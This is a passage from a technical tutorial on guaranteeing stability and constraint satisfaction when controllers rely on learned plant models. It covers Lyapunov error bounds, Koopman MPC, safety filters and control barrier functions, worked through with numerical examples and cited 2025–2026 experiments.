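Suppose the model of the example plant has a closed-loop factor of 0.406, and take V = |x|, so that L = 1. On the model, V falls by 0.594|x| per step. If the model error is at most δ everywhere, V also falls on the plant as long as |x| is above δ/0.594, or 1.68δ. The state ends up within 1.68δ of the target, and a constant error of δ would hold it at that distance. This is practical stability, in which the deviation shrinks to some threshold and then stops shrinking.

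If the error is instead at most c|x|, V falls at every state as long as c is below 0.594, and the plant converges to the target itself. The earlier least-squares bound of 0.025√(x² + u²) becomes 0.032|x| when u = −0.794x, so c is 0.032, well below the limit. A constant bound of 0.035, which the same data give for states and inputs between −1 and 1, would guarantee only that the state gets within 0.06 of the target.

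The argument uses only the size of the error, so it is as conservative as the small-gain theorem. If the plant responds to m·u where the model has u, both guarantee stability only for m from 0.25 to 1.75, although the loop is stable up to m = 2.77.

The choice of V also affects the result. With V = x² on the interval from −1 to 1, L is 2 and the decrease on the model is 0.835x². For an error of 0.01, the guaranteed bound on the deviation is then 0.15, nine times as large as with V = |x|. Convergence can no longer be proved for a proportional error, because near zero 0.835x² is smaller than any positive multiple of |x|. Proofs with quadratic Lyapunov functions usually avoid this problem by bounding the slope of V by a multiple of |x|, which works because the slope of x² also shrinks towards zero.

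Finally, the error bound has to hold at every state the closed loop reaches. If the engineer has verified a bound of 0.1 only for |x| up to 0.1, the state can move from 0.1 to 0.14, where the error has no verified bound. The proof covers only starting states in a set "V at most c" that lies inside the verified region and that the state can't leave.

Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026) use the argument to choose feedback gains in *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*. Their drone subtracts a learned estimate of wind and other unmodelled forces, and the remaining error determines how closely it can track its path. Higher gains reduce the deviation but make the drone react violently to small errors, so they look for the lowest gains that keep the deviation within a given tolerance. On the example plant, halving a constant model error lets the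 engineer lower the gain from 0.79 to 0.50 without increasing the guaranteed deviation.

### Replanning at every step

Many nonlinear controllers use model predictive control (MPC). At every step, the controller computes the sequence of inputs with the lowest predicted cost over the next N steps, applies only the first input, then replans from the new measurement.

For an exact model, the optimal cost of the plan serves as the Lyapunov function. At the next step, the controller could keep the rest of the old plan and append one input. If that input adds no more to the total cost than it removes, the new plan's cost is lower than the old plan's by at least the cost of the step just taken. Terminal conditions ensure this by requiring the plan to end in a small set around the target where a known local controller works, and by adding a terminal cost that accounts for everything after the plan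 ends.

The plant doesn't arrive exactly where a learned model predicted, so the rest of the old plan starts from a slightly wrong state. If the model has a Lipschitz constant L̄, a deviation of |e| can grow to L̄ⁱ|e| after i more predicted steps. *Stability of data-driven Koopman MPC with terminal conditions* (Schimperna, Bold and colleagues, 2025) bounds the resulting increase in the plan's cost. With a proportional error bound, the increase is at most a multiple of |x|² + |u|², and the multiple goes to zero as the model improves. Once the multiple is small enough, the plan's cost falls at every step and the plant converges to the target. Two earlier analyses, *Data-driven MPC with terminal conditions in the Koopman framework* (2024) and *Kernel EDMD for data-driven nonlinear Koopman MPC with stability guarantees* (2025), had established only practical stability.

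The proof also needs a constant error bound, to ensure that the controller can still find a plan at the next step. The controller tightens the real limits by a safety margin that grows with each predicted step. In the paper's example, an oscillator with two states that must stay between −1.9 and 1.9, the estimated error is 0.05 and L̄ is 2.27. The margin is 1.0 after four steps but would be 2.3 after five, which exceeds the limit of 1.9, so the controller can plan at most four steps ahead. Reducing the model's error to 0.005 extends this to nine.

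The better model needs a lot of data. The method, a kernel version of the Koopman models described earlier, places centres throughout the region and takes several samples with different inputs close to each one. The less accurate model used 352 centres with 25 samples each, or 8,800 in total, and the better one used about 33,000 samples. One part of the proportional bound depends on the fill distance h, the largest distance from any state in the region to the nearest centre. For the kernel in the example, this part shrinks only as √h, so halving it takes 16 times as many centres with two state variables and 4,096 times as many with six. The closer the centres are to each other, the closer the samples must also be to their centres.

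In the simulation, the state stopped converging at some distance from the target with the ordinary kernel models. Forcing the fit to be exact at the target, which makes the error bound proportional, brought the state much closer. More data therefore can't replace an exact fit at the target. The theorem doesn't certify this loop, because Schimperna and colleagues estimated the error bounds from simulations. They also describe the accuracy their proof requires as conservative and the result as qualitative.

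An engineer can also leave out the terminal conditions and plan further ahead. *Data-driven Model Predictive Control* (Schimperna, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) proves convergence for long enough horizons, again with a proportional error bound. The plant must be cost controllable, meaning that the optimal cost over any horizon is at most a fixed multiple of the cost of the current state. For the example plant the multiple is 1.952. If the horizon is too short, the controller may fail to stabilise the plant. A controller that minimises only the current x² + u² always chooses zero input, and the example plant diverges. Counting one more step gives u = −0.6x, which stabilises the plant by multiplying the state by 0.6 at each step.

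Shang, Cortés and Zheng (2025), in *On the Exponential Stability of Koopman Model Predictive Control*, prove a similar result for controllers that plan with a Koopman model, which is linear in an extended set of coordinates. Near the target, the plant converges exponentially if the model's one-step error in all these coordinates is at most a sufficiently small multiple of |x|. The multiple depends on the model, the cost function and the region, and they note that this bound is generally difficult to enforce while fitting the model. They suggest a simpler sufficient condition: the error vanishes faster than the state and input do as both approach the target, which means that the model has the right first derivatives there.

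In the pendulum example, the extra coordinate is the sine of the angle, and the fitted model was adjusted to meet the conditions. A controller based on the ordinary linearisation had a control cost 0.13% higher than the Koopman controller's when the pendulum started close to upright, and 9.2% higher when it started furthest from upright.

### The loop in the model and the loop on the plant

The need for correct derivatives is easy to overlook, because a Koopman controller can pass a stability check on its own model without them. Abuduweili and Liu (2026), in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots*, explain why. Let Φ be the encoder, which maps the state x to the extended coordinates z. On the model, the loop is

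z(t+1) = (A − BK) z(t)

where A and B are the fitted matrices and K is the feedback gain. The model feeds its own predictions back into itself. On the plant, the controller measures x at every step and encodes it again, so the deployed loop is

x(t+1) = f(x(t), −KΦ(x(t)))

They give an example with one state, the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x + 0.2x² + u. The encoder produces the coordinates x and x², and the model predicts

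next x = 1.1x + 0.2x² + u

next x² = −0.1x + 0.9x² − 0.75u

The model predicts x exactly but x² poorly. LQR assigns x a gain of only 0.022 and x² a gain of −0.863. These gains stabilize the model, giving closed-loop eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.38. On the plant, however, a small deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 − 0.022 = 1.078 per step. Starting from x = 0.01, the model predicts x = 0.0027 after 30 steps, but the plant reaches 1.29.

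The controller stabilises the model but fails on the plant because it relies on x² moving independently of x, which is possible only in the model. After one step from x = 0.01, the model predicts x² = −0.0008, although a square can't be negative. The controller relies on this negative value to push x back. On the plant, the controller computes x² from the new measurement and gets about 0.0001, so hardly any feedback remains.

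### When stability on the model carries over

Near the target, only the derivatives matter. Let J be the derivative of the encoder there, and let A_f and B_f be the derivatives of the plant with respect to the state and the input. Small deviations on the plant then follow the matrix

F = A_f − B_f K J

Suppose the model reproduces this motion, so that (A − BK)J = JF. If v is a deviation that the plant multiplies by λ at each step, then

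(A − BK) Jv = J F v = λ Jv

and the model multiplies Jv by the same λ. Every eigenvalue of the real loop is then also an eigenvalue of the model's loop. If all the model's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, the plant is stable near the target.

Abuduweili and Liu prove that an approximate match is enough for stability to carry over if the norm of the mismatch, JF − (A − BK)J, is smaller than the distance from A − BK to the nearest matrix with an eigenvalue of magnitude 1. In the example with x², the norm is 0.083 and the distance is 0.023, so the test correctly does not certify stability. A loop that fails this test may still be stable.

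The engineer can make the match hold for every gain by requiring AJ = JA_f and B = JB_f. In the example, this sets the coefficients −0.1 and −0.75 to zero. LQR then puts a gain of 0.703 on x, the same gain it would give for a linear plant with the coefficient 1.1, and the real loop factor is 0.397.

The extra coordinate is still useful farther from the origin, because the matched controller also has a gain of 0.199 on x², which cancels almost all of the plant's quadratic term. From x = 4, this controller brings the state to 1.6 in one step. With the linear rule u = −0.703x, the state rises to 4.8 and then diverges.

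### Forty controllers that worked only on their own models

Abuduweili and Liu tested this on four simulated plants that fall over without control: a cart balancing a pole in two different simulators, a cart balancing two jointed poles, and an upright double pendulum. For each plant, they trained ten Koopman models with a standard neural-network method, using about two million recorded transitions and different random seeds. All 40 controllers stabilised their own model, but none stabilised the plant at the target. In one run with two poles tilted by 0.6°, the model predicted a recovery, but the simulated poles fell.

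Their own method, Tangent-Invariant Koopman (TIK), first fits A_f and B_f to recorded transitions near the target. It then builds A and B so that they match this fit at every step of training, and trains the rest of the model to predict the plant's behaviour further away. All 40 TIK controllers stabilised the plant. They also tested several other methods, again with ten models per plant:

| Method | Stable on cart-pole, first simulator | Stable on cart-pole, second simulator | Stable on double cart-pole | Stable on double pendulum |
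|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Koopman | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard Koopman with a penalty on errors in the extra coordinates | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Deep Koopman with control, an earlier published method | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Koopman models forced to be stable, each of two variants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural-network model with MPC | 10 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| TIK | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The 40 failures therefore reflect one way of training more than Koopman models in general. An earlier published method stabilised 29 of 40 plants without explicitly matching the derivatives. Dropping one auxiliary term from the standard training objective also helped somewhat, though 28 of 40 controllers were still unstable. Changing the LQR cost weights made almost no difference. The methods differed most clearly on the double cart-pole, where only one controller other than TIK's was stable.

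Failures were rarer on plants that are stable without control, but in a wider set of models, 8 of 38 controllers still destabilised such a plant.

Near the target, TIK has no advantage over a linear model, so the simpler linear design is the better choice for balancing alone. TIK's feedback there is exactly the LQR gain of the local fit. On the double cart-pole, LQR and linear MPC based on that fit succeeded in 90% of runs, while TIK succeeded in 83% even after training on additional data. TIK does better on large movements. When a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright with 2 milliseconds of planning time per step, TIK succeeded every time and the fitted linear model succeeded half the time.

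All of these experiments ran in simulation.

### Why accurate predictions are not enough

On one of the cart-poles, the standard models and the models with the penalty predicted the state 14 steps ahead almost equally well, with errors of 0.013 and 0.012. The largest eigenvalue of the real loop was typically 1.020 for the standard models and 0.985 for the models with the penalty. The neural-network model predicted the double cart-pole and the double pendulum more accurately than the Koopman models, but only one of its 20 controllers was stable.

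One reason is that a model with a low average error can still have a large relative error near the target. Suppose a model of the example plant is exact except within 0.01 of the target, where the error is 0.7x. Over states between −1 and 1, the root-mean-square error is only 0.0004. But near the target the loop factor is 0.406 + 0.7 = 1.106, so the state never settles there. It still stays within about 0.01 of the target, as the transfer argument guarantees for a small constant error.

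The standard Koopman controllers had a more serious problem. Their training objective measures errors mainly in the physical state, but the controller uses all the coordinates. Some models had gains with a norm of more than 6,000, so an error of 0.001 in an extra coordinate could change the input by 6 units, when the actuators in these benchmarks could deliver only 10 or 20 units.

Penalising errors in the extra coordinates helps, but the penalty is again an average. On the double cart-pole, a heavy penalty reduced the typical derivative mismatch from 265 to 11, but every controller was still unstable. Directly penalising the mismatch at the target still left 45 of 46 controllers unstable. TIK avoids this by building the match into the model's equations instead of trading it off against prediction error.

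### Models that are stable by construction

Some methods keep long predictions from growing without bound by restricting the learned model so that it can't diverge. This is reasonable for a plant that settles by itself, but it rules out the correct model for an unstable plant. If the plant multiplies a small deviation v by λ > 1 without control, a model with the right derivatives satisfies AJv = λJv, so A must also have the eigenvalue λ. A model whose eigenvalues are all smaller than 1 in magnitude therefore can't match the plant at the target.

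A controller designed from a mismatched model can still work. The closest such model to the example plant has a coefficient just below 1, and its LQR gain of about 0.618 still stabilises the plant. But on a plant with a coefficient above 1.62, the same gain is too small and the loop diverges. Under this restriction, the model can't represent the motion that the controller has to counteract. In Abuduweili and Liu's experiments, none of the 80 controllers based on such models stabilised its plant.

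A more careful approach allows the model to be unstable without control and forces only its closed loop to be stable. In *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, Min, Richards and Azizan (2023) train a model, a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Wherever the model violates the Lyapunov condition under the controller, the method changes the prediction just enough to satisfy it. The learned loop is then stable for any network weights, including random ones before training, so its stability is no evidence that the controller stabilizes the plant.

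For the plant, they prove a separate theorem. The state reaches a distance r from the target if

(L_plant + L_model) d + ε < α c r²/M

Here d is the largest distance from any state and its chosen input to the nearest sample, and ε is the largest error on the samples. L_plant and L_model are Lipschitz constants, α is the enforced decay rate of V, c is a constant such that V(x) ≥ c|x|², and M is the steepest slope of V outside the target region.

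Meeting this condition takes a lot of data. Suppose V = ½|x|², α = 1 and both Lipschitz constants are 1.5. With 100,000 noise-free samples on an even grid over two states and one input, each between −1 and 1, even a perfect fit guarantees only that the state gets within 0.56 of the target. Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes about three billion samples. The experiments used 100,000, so this theorem gives no useful guarantee for the systems that did well in simulation.

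### Checking the derivatives, then the margin

An engineer can test a controller near the target without trusting the nonlinear model. The first thing to check is that the policy's input at the target actually holds the plant there, since otherwise the plant can't converge to it. The engineer then fits A_f and B_f to short transitions around the target, with inputs varied independently of the state, and differentiates the whole policy, including any encoder. If the policy responds to a small deviation x with the input −K₀x, the estimated loop is

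F̂ = Â_f − B̂_f K₀

If F̂ has an eigenvalue of magnitude above 1, the controller is probably unstable, even if the loop is stable in the model. For the faulty controller in the example with x², this magnitude is 1.078. Comparing AJ with JÂ_f and B with JB̂_f then shows which part of the model is wrong. The test needs only the derivative of the policy, so it also works for a neural network trained without any model.

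Even if all the eigenvalues of F̂ have magnitude below 1, the engineer has to allow for the error in F̂. Abuduweili and Liu bound this error using limits on the measurement noise and on the plant's curvature (how quickly its derivatives change). If the bound is smaller than the distance from F̂ to the nearest real matrix with an eigenvalue of magnitude 1, the plant is stable near the target.

Suppose an engineer runs the plant with the x² term under u = −0.703x, starts it once at a distance d from the target, and measures the next state with an error of up to 0.01. Dividing that measurement by d gives the loop factor to within 0.2d + 0.01/d, where the first term comes from the curvature and the second from the noise. The curvature term grows with d while the noise term shrinks, so the uncertainty is smallest at d = 0.22, where it is 0.09. If the measured factor is 0.40, the tolerance is 0.60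 and the loop passes. With the same numbers, the transfer argument guarantees convergence from any state within 2.5 of the target. If the noise could reach 0.5, the uncertainty would be at least 0.63 and the test would be inconclusive, even though the loop is stable.

The same thing happened in the experiments. All 20 TIK controllers tested passed in six combinations of plant and data. On the double cart-pole with measurement errors of up to 0.000001, none passed, although all 20 were stable. This plant leaves little tolerance, since even its stable loops can have eigenvalues as large as 0.995. Real sensors also have far larger errors. For example, a 16-bit angle encoder resolves only about 0.0001 radians.

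The passes aren't formal certificates either, because Abuduweili and Liu estimated the curvature from data. In one set of 100 fits, 20 estimates were too low. If an engineer can derive a curvature limit from the plant's physics, that limit is a better choice.

The engineer has to repeat the check for every target. A pendulum has different derivatives when hanging and when upright, and Abuduweili and Liu prove that no Koopman model of this kind with a linear input term can match both. Adding products of the input and the coordinates removes this obstacle. Abuduweili and Liu used one model with such terms to stabilise a simulated seven-joint arm at six positions, but they had to match the derivatives at each one.

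## Keeping constraints with a safety filter built on a learned model

A stability proof doesn't guarantee that the plant satisfies its constraints on the way to the target, so a safety filter enforces them separately. The filter sits between the policy and the actuators and changes a proposed input only if that input could lead to a violation, immediately or later. It checks this by predicting the plant's response with a model. If that model is learned from data, the guarantee that the constraints hold depends on the model error.

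### How far out the actuator can hold the state

Suppose the example plant's state must satisfy |x| ≤ 3, and its actuator can deliver at most 0.5 in either direction. As in the earlier example with a weaker actuator, checking only the next state against the limit is not enough, because from 2.8 the state passes 3 after three steps even with no disturbance and the actuator at full strength.

The filter therefore has to enforce an invariant set inside the limit. Let d be a bound on the difference between the next state and the model's prediction, including both model error and disturbance. The earlier condition at the edge c of the set becomes 1.2c − 0.5 + d ≤ c. The set must also satisfy d ≤ c, because even when the input brings the predicted state to zero, the actual state can be d away.

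The largest such interval has half-width c = 2.5 − 5d, where d is the combined error, as long as c is at least d. The half-width is 2.5 with no error, 1.5 with an error of 0.2, and 0.5 with an error of 0.4. When d exceeds about 0.417, no such interval exists and the guarantee is lost, even though the interval is still about 0.83 wide at that limit.

The filter then accepts an input u if |1.2x + u| ≤ c − d. Engineers call subtracting d "constraint tightening", and all robust filters use some form of it.

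With a proportional error bound, d depends on the state and input. Suppose disturbances reach at most 0.1 and the model error is at most 0.025√(x² + u²), the bound from the earlier least-squares example. At the edge of the safe set, the model error then adds about 0.046. The linear model is accurate enough here that the safe set is only slightly smaller, with a half-width of 1.77 compared with 2.0 for a perfect model.

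### Reachability analysis

The largest invariant set is easy to find for one state. For more complicated plants, reachability analysis computes it by working backward from the limits. Let h(x) = 3 − |x| be the distance to the limit. The engineer starts with V₀ = h and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ h(x), max over u of min over |w| ≤ d of Vₖ(f̂(x, u) + w) }

until V stops changing. Vₖ(x) is the smallest distance to the limit over the next k steps, if the controller does as well as possible and the errors are as bad as possible. The states with V ≥ 0 at the end form the largest safe set. The learned model enters as f̂, and the minimum over w does the tightening.

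With d = 0.2, the half-width for the example plant starts at 3, shrinks to 2.75, 2.54 and 2.37 in the first three rounds, and converges to 1.5. Stopping early is unsafe because the half-width is still 1.74 after ten rounds, and a state between 1.5 and 1.74 can escape later.

During operation the filter only looks up V, which is fast. But V must first be calculated on a grid over all states, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

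### Control barrier functions

An engineer who can't compute the largest set may still be able to write down a smaller one. A control barrier function b is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. At each step the filter solves

minimise |u − u_policy|² subject to b(f̂(x, u)) ≥ (1 − η) b(x) + ρ

where η, between 0 and 1, limits how fast the state may approach the edge, and ρ is the tightening margin. If L is a Lipschitz constant of b, then ρ = Ld covers the error.

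For the example plant with d = 0.2, take b = 1.5 − |x|, η = 0.5 and ρ = 0.2. At x = 1, the predicted next state may be at most 1.05. If the policy proposes zero input, the prediction is 1.2, so the filter applies an input of −0.15. The plain invariance rule would have allowed zero input because its limit is 1.3. A smaller η makes the filter intervene earlier, when a smaller correction is enough.

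The optimisation involves only one step and is often a small quadratic program. Finding b is harder, because it must leave an allowed input at every state in the set, and there is no general method for finding one for nonlinear plants. Sometimes the input doesn't affect the constraint within one step, as when a drone's thrust changes its climb rate first and its altitude later. To handle this, Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, add a second barrier that combines altitude and climb rate.

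Several groups train a neural network as b, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) does so in the internal encoding of a world model. The engineer must then verify that the learned b satisfies the barrier condition, as well as bound the error of f̂.

A list of candidate models can also replace the margin ρ. *LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) ranks thousands of models by how well they predicted the last few steps. The filter then enforces the barrier condition for every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best model's error. Raising the tolerance from zero extends the condition from the best model alone to, eventually, the whole list. The method works even when the unknown quantities enter the dynamics nonlinearly. Updating 11,341 models took under a millisecond on a laptop processor.

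The safety proof by AL-Sunni and colleagues requires the list to contain a model that is at least as pessimistic about b as the real plant, and the tolerance to be large enough to keep that model. The necessary tolerance is unknown during operation, so they chose it by experiment.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter avoids computing a large safe set by searching for a backup plan at every step:

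minimise |u₀ − u_policy|² over plans u₀, …, u_N₋₁

subject to xᵢ₊₁ = f̂(xᵢ, uᵢ), all xᵢ and uᵢ within tightened limits, and x_N in a terminal set

The filter leaves the policy's input unchanged if that input has a valid backup plan. As in model predictive control, the filter applies only the first input and then replans. The terminal set can be small, as long as a known controller keeps the plant inside it.

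On the example plant, the rule u = −1.2x works for |x| up to 0.4, where it needs an input of at most 0.48. With an exact model and no disturbances, a filter can certify states up to 1.66 by planning five steps ahead, 2.16 with ten steps, and 2.45 with twenty. The states from which a backup controller can safely reach an invariant set form a larger invariant set, because after one step of a valid plan, the rest of the plan is still valid. The filter relies on this property, and *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) builds on it.

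With model error, the margin has to grow with each planned step, as in the earlier predictive controllers. On the example plant, an error of 0.2 per step would use up half of the limit of 3 after five steps. Tube-based tightening, which Brunke and colleagues describe, relies on a second controller that steers the plant back towards the planned path. With a gain of 0.794, this controller keeps the deviation from that path within 0.34, so the planned states must stay within 2.66. Its corrections can take up to 0.27 of the actuator's 0.5, which leaves 0.23 for the plan.

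This design does most of its computing during operation. The planning problem is a quadratic program for a linear model with linear limits, but for a neural network it is nonconvex and can be slow to solve. Model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation, simulates one fixed backup policy and takes over if the simulation fails. The review *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that such methods are limited because they evaluate the policy only through the backup manoeuvre. If the backup is to brake in a straight line, the filter may block a policy that was about to steer safely around an obstacle.

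In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) build the tube from an ensemble of networks. They add a constraint that keeps every plan in regions where the networks agree, since an optimiser otherwise tends to find plans that look safe only because the model is wrong. Their proof assumes that the ensemble's average prediction is correct wherever the networks agree closely enough, which the earlier discussion of ensembles showed is a strong assumption.

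### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the policy

In all of these designs, proving that the constraints are satisfied requires no assumption about the policy. An engineer can therefore retrain or replace the policy without repeating the proof, provided that the error bound covers every input the filter may pass on. A bound measured under one policy may not cover all of those inputs.

Kushwaha and Biron tested how well a filter works with policies that never trained with one. They took 120 simulated policies and checked statistically whether at most 5% of each policy's runs were unsafe. On their own, 78 passed. With a filter added after training, 114 passed, including every policy for two walking and running robots whose training had ignored their speed limit. For those, the average reward fell from 7,267 to 543, because the filter had to slow them down. The filter has no knowledge of the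 task and leaves all progress to the policy. (*CBF-RL* (2025) also uses a filter during training, so that the policy learns to need fewer corrections.)

### When the filter has no allowed input

If the error bound holds and the plant starts inside a true invariant set, a robust filter always finds an allowed input. If either assumption fails, the optimisation may have no solution, so the engineer has to decide beforehand what the filter should do then.

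When the filter's optimization problem has no feasible solution, a common choice is to add a slack variable, which permits a constraint violation but penalizes it heavily. AL-Sunni and colleagues instead passed on the policy's input unchanged. In their simulations, every collision under the rival adaptive filters came after such a step, close to an obstacle. A predictive filter can do better by continuing with the last valid backup plan.

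Kushwaha and Biron suggest a check before training that divides the actuator's largest one-step effect on b by the margin ρ and treats a ratio below 2 as a warning. On the example plant the ratio is 0.5/d, and the safe interval disappears when the ratio falls below 1.2, the plant's growth factor. The check was only a rough guide in their experiments. A filter worked on a task with a ratio of 1.38, despite the warning, but failed on one with a ratio of 0.91, where a robot had to turn before it could push away from a wall. On the second task, the filter looked one step ahead and needed slack on 10.6% of steps, and 26% of runs were unsafe. A larger margin only led to more slack.

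A more accurate model doesn't help if the actuator is too weak. Kushwaha and Biron made a simulated drone 5% heavier, and it broke its altitude limit in every run. They replaced the filter's learned model with the physical model of the original drone. This made the one-step error 10 to 1,000 times smaller, but the heavier drone still broke the limit every time. Its thrust could vary by only 10% around the level the original drone needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of that margin.

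### How failure chances add up

Brunke and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which hold for every possible disturbance, from probabilistic ones, which hold with a chosen probability. Engineers need the probabilistic kind when the noise is unbounded. With Gaussian noise and limited input, the example plant will eventually leave any interval, and the design determines only how long this is likely to take.

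If each step fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in T steps is 1 − (1 − p)ᵀ. Even without independence, it is at most Tp. Suppose the noise on the example plant has a standard deviation of 0.1, the model is exact, and the policy always steers as close to one edge of the safe interval as the filter allows. With a margin of 0.2, the interval's half-width is 1.5, and the state crosses the edge with a probability of 2.3% per step, or 90% within 100 steps. Doubling the margin to 0.4 lowers the chance over 100 steps to 0.3% but shrinks the half-width to 0.5. Over 10,000 steps, which take less than two minutes in a loop that runs 100 times a second, the chance with this larger margin is 27%.

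Kushwaha and Biron also found that violations were much more common per run than per step. With their filter, the walking robot exceeded its speed limit on only 2.4% of steps, but 80% of runs contained a violation. For the running robot, the share of violating steps rounded to 0.0%, but 28% of runs were unsafe.

Limiting the total chance of a constraint violation by limiting the chance at each step takes a lot of data. For eight constraints over 250 steps and a total failure chance of 5%, each check may fail with a probability of at most 0.0025%. Conformal calibration needs at least 39,999 scores to give a finite margin at that level. Changing the policy would invalidate those scores.

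Kushwaha and Biron therefore test whole runs. They fix a list of margins in advance and test them from largest to smallest, running the finished controller 300 times with each. A margin passes if at most eight runs are unsafe. They stop at the first failure and keep the last margin that passed. With 95% confidence, the true share of unsafe runs with that margin is at most 5%. The test requires no assumption about the model, but its guarantee covers only one fixed controller under the tested starting states and conditions. For the walking robot, a certified margin reduced unsafe runs to 0.1% but also reduced the reward by 88%.

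None of this applies to an error bound that has a 95% probability of holding at all states and inputs simultaneously, because the 5% chance that the bound fails doesn't recur at each step.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The clearest comparisons use the same filter with and without a way to correct its model or margin:

| Test | Fixed model or margin | Adapted model or margin |
|---|---|---|
| Real drone passing an obstacle in wind from a fan (AL-Sunni and colleagues) | 6 of 8 flights crossed the safety boundary | 0 of 8 |
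| Simulated drone flying through five gates with reversing wind and an unknown load (AL-Sunni and colleagues) | 14 of 26 runs unsafe, none reached the goal | All 26 safe and at the goal |
| Simulated walking robot (Kushwaha and Biron) | 31.9% of steps above the speed limit | 2.4% |
| Simulated running robot (Kushwaha and Biron) | 72.3% of steps above the speed limit | 0.0% |

The difference in the real drone flights is probably too large to be due to chance. Still, eight flights without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence. The drone also used a tolerance of zero, so these flights tested fast adaptation but not protection against several models at once. In simulation, a larger tolerance kept the drone further from obstacles, raising the median closest distance from 16.7 to 26.7 centimetres.

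AL-Sunni and colleagues also tried a filter that guarded against a fixed worst case. It was safe in all 26 simulated runs but never reached the goal, because it flew the drone out of the arena within 0.35 seconds. Three rival adaptive filters succeeded in 62% to 88% of runs. Their models could represent the wind but not the load's effect on the controls, which may explain part of the gap.

The speed-limit results instead come from the identification problem described earlier, since the data was collected by a policy with very little added noise. Kushwaha and Biron first set the margin to cover 95% of the model errors under that policy, but under the trained policies coverage fell as low as 0.2% for the running robot and 3% for the drones. In one drone model, the estimated effect of a motor even had the wrong sign. Stronger random inputs during data collection raised typical coverage on the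 drones to between 88% and 96%. Recalculating the margin for the old model also restored coverage, but made the margin 5 to 13 times as large and used up much of the actuators' authority.

Better data were not enough for the walking and running robots. The improvement in the table came from adjusting the margin during training, increasing it whenever it failed to cover an error and decreasing it slightly whenever it covered the error.

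In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) keep the learned model out of the safety filter. Their 23-tonne machine has no sensors for its gear or hydraulic pressures. They trained a neural-network simulator on recorded data and used it to train a policy that makes the loader follow speed commands. The loader and this policy together behave roughly like a simple second-order system, and the predictive filter uses that simple model to plan four times a second. A safety margin accounts for the remaining error, such as the effect of uneven ground, so the guarantee depends on the margin being large enough. The filter avoided every obstacle in simulation, and Roullier and colleagues report that the whole system kept the real machine safe under production conditions.

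Some hardware tests also rely on a physical buffer. In *ORN-CBF* (2025), model mismatch and sensor noise occasionally pushed the value of a ground robot's learned barrier function slightly below zero, but a small buffer zone around the obstacles prevented collisions. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) states that the experiments in a similar test support the barrier condition but do not formally verify it.

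Frauenknecht and colleagues simulated a cart-pole 100,000 times, and every state stayed inside the predicted tube. For that test, they assumed they knew the noise bound and the smoothness constants. In their full training experiments, they dropped several of the robust terms, so the formal guarantee no longer applied. The filter still produced fewer constraint violations than an earlier neural-network filter on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone.

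*V-OCBF* (2025) tested robustness by adding random noise of up to 20% of the control range to the filter's output, and safety rates fell only slightly. This test is weaker than it appears because random noise averages out over time, whereas model error can push in the same direction at every step.

### Reading the filter's log

A filter's log can show that an error bound is failing before the plant breaks a limit, provided that the log records prediction errors as well as interventions. Suppose the filter for the example plant uses d = 0.2, which gives a half-width of 1.5, but an unmodelled load pushes the state by 0.3 at every step. The policy's proposed input is always zero. Starting from zero, the state moves to 0.30, 0.66 and 1.09, where the filter first intervenes, with an input of −0.01. The next state is 1.6. The filter now requires an input of −0.62, which is more than the actuator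 can deliver, and the state passes the limit of 3 seven steps later.

With a constant push of 0.3, the actuator can hold the state only up to 1.0, so the plant was beyond recovery before the first intervention. But the first step had already produced a prediction error of 0.3, above the supposed maximum of 0.2. A single such error anywhere in the safe set disproves a hard bound. For a probabilistic bound, the engineer compares the share of errors above the bound with the promised rate.

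A robust filter with a true invariant set and a valid error bound never has an infeasible step, so the engineer should treat each one as a failed assumption, even if it caused no harm. The error bound may be wrong, a state measurement may be faulty, or the set may never have been invariant.

Frequent interventions are harder to interpret. Kushwaha and Biron's running robot was close to its speed limit on 99% of steps because it earned more reward by going faster. But if the intervention rate rises while the policy and task stay the same, that suggests the plant has changed, especially if the prediction errors keep the same sign.

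A log with few interventions doesn't validate the bound. Kushwaha and Biron's drones came close to a limit on at most 3% of steps, and most of them stayed safe even without a margin. A policy that flies closer to the limits would depend on the bound far more often, so the engineer should check how well the bound held on the steps near a limit before relying on it.

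## Judging a policy trained by reinforcement learning

A safety filter can keep a policy within its limits, but whether the plant settles at its target depends on the policy. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error to lower the expected total cost. Schoellig and colleagues list the closed-loop guarantees of model-free reinforcement learning as "none intrinsic". A guarantee therefore has to come from analysing the objective, the training method or the finished policy.

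### The best policy can be an unstable one

Most reinforcement-learning methods multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ before adding up the costs, where the discount γ is below 1. This makes learning easier and keeps the sum finite over an endless run, but the sum can stay finite even when the state diverges.

Take the example plant without disturbances, with the cost x² + 10u² and a discount of 0.5. The discounted Riccati equation is

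p = 1 + 14.4γp/(10 + γp)

and the optimal gain is 1.2γp/(10 + γp). This gives p = 2.73 and a gain of 0.144, so the closed-loop factor is 1.056. The policy is exactly optimal, yet the state grows tenfold every 42 steps. The objective barely registers the growth, because 99.7% of the discounted cost arises in the first ten steps. The gain that is optimal without discounting, 0.488, would stabilise the plant, but its discounted cost is 66% higher. A perfect learning algorithm would reject it.

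| Discount | Optimal gain | Closed-loop factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.058 | 1.142 |
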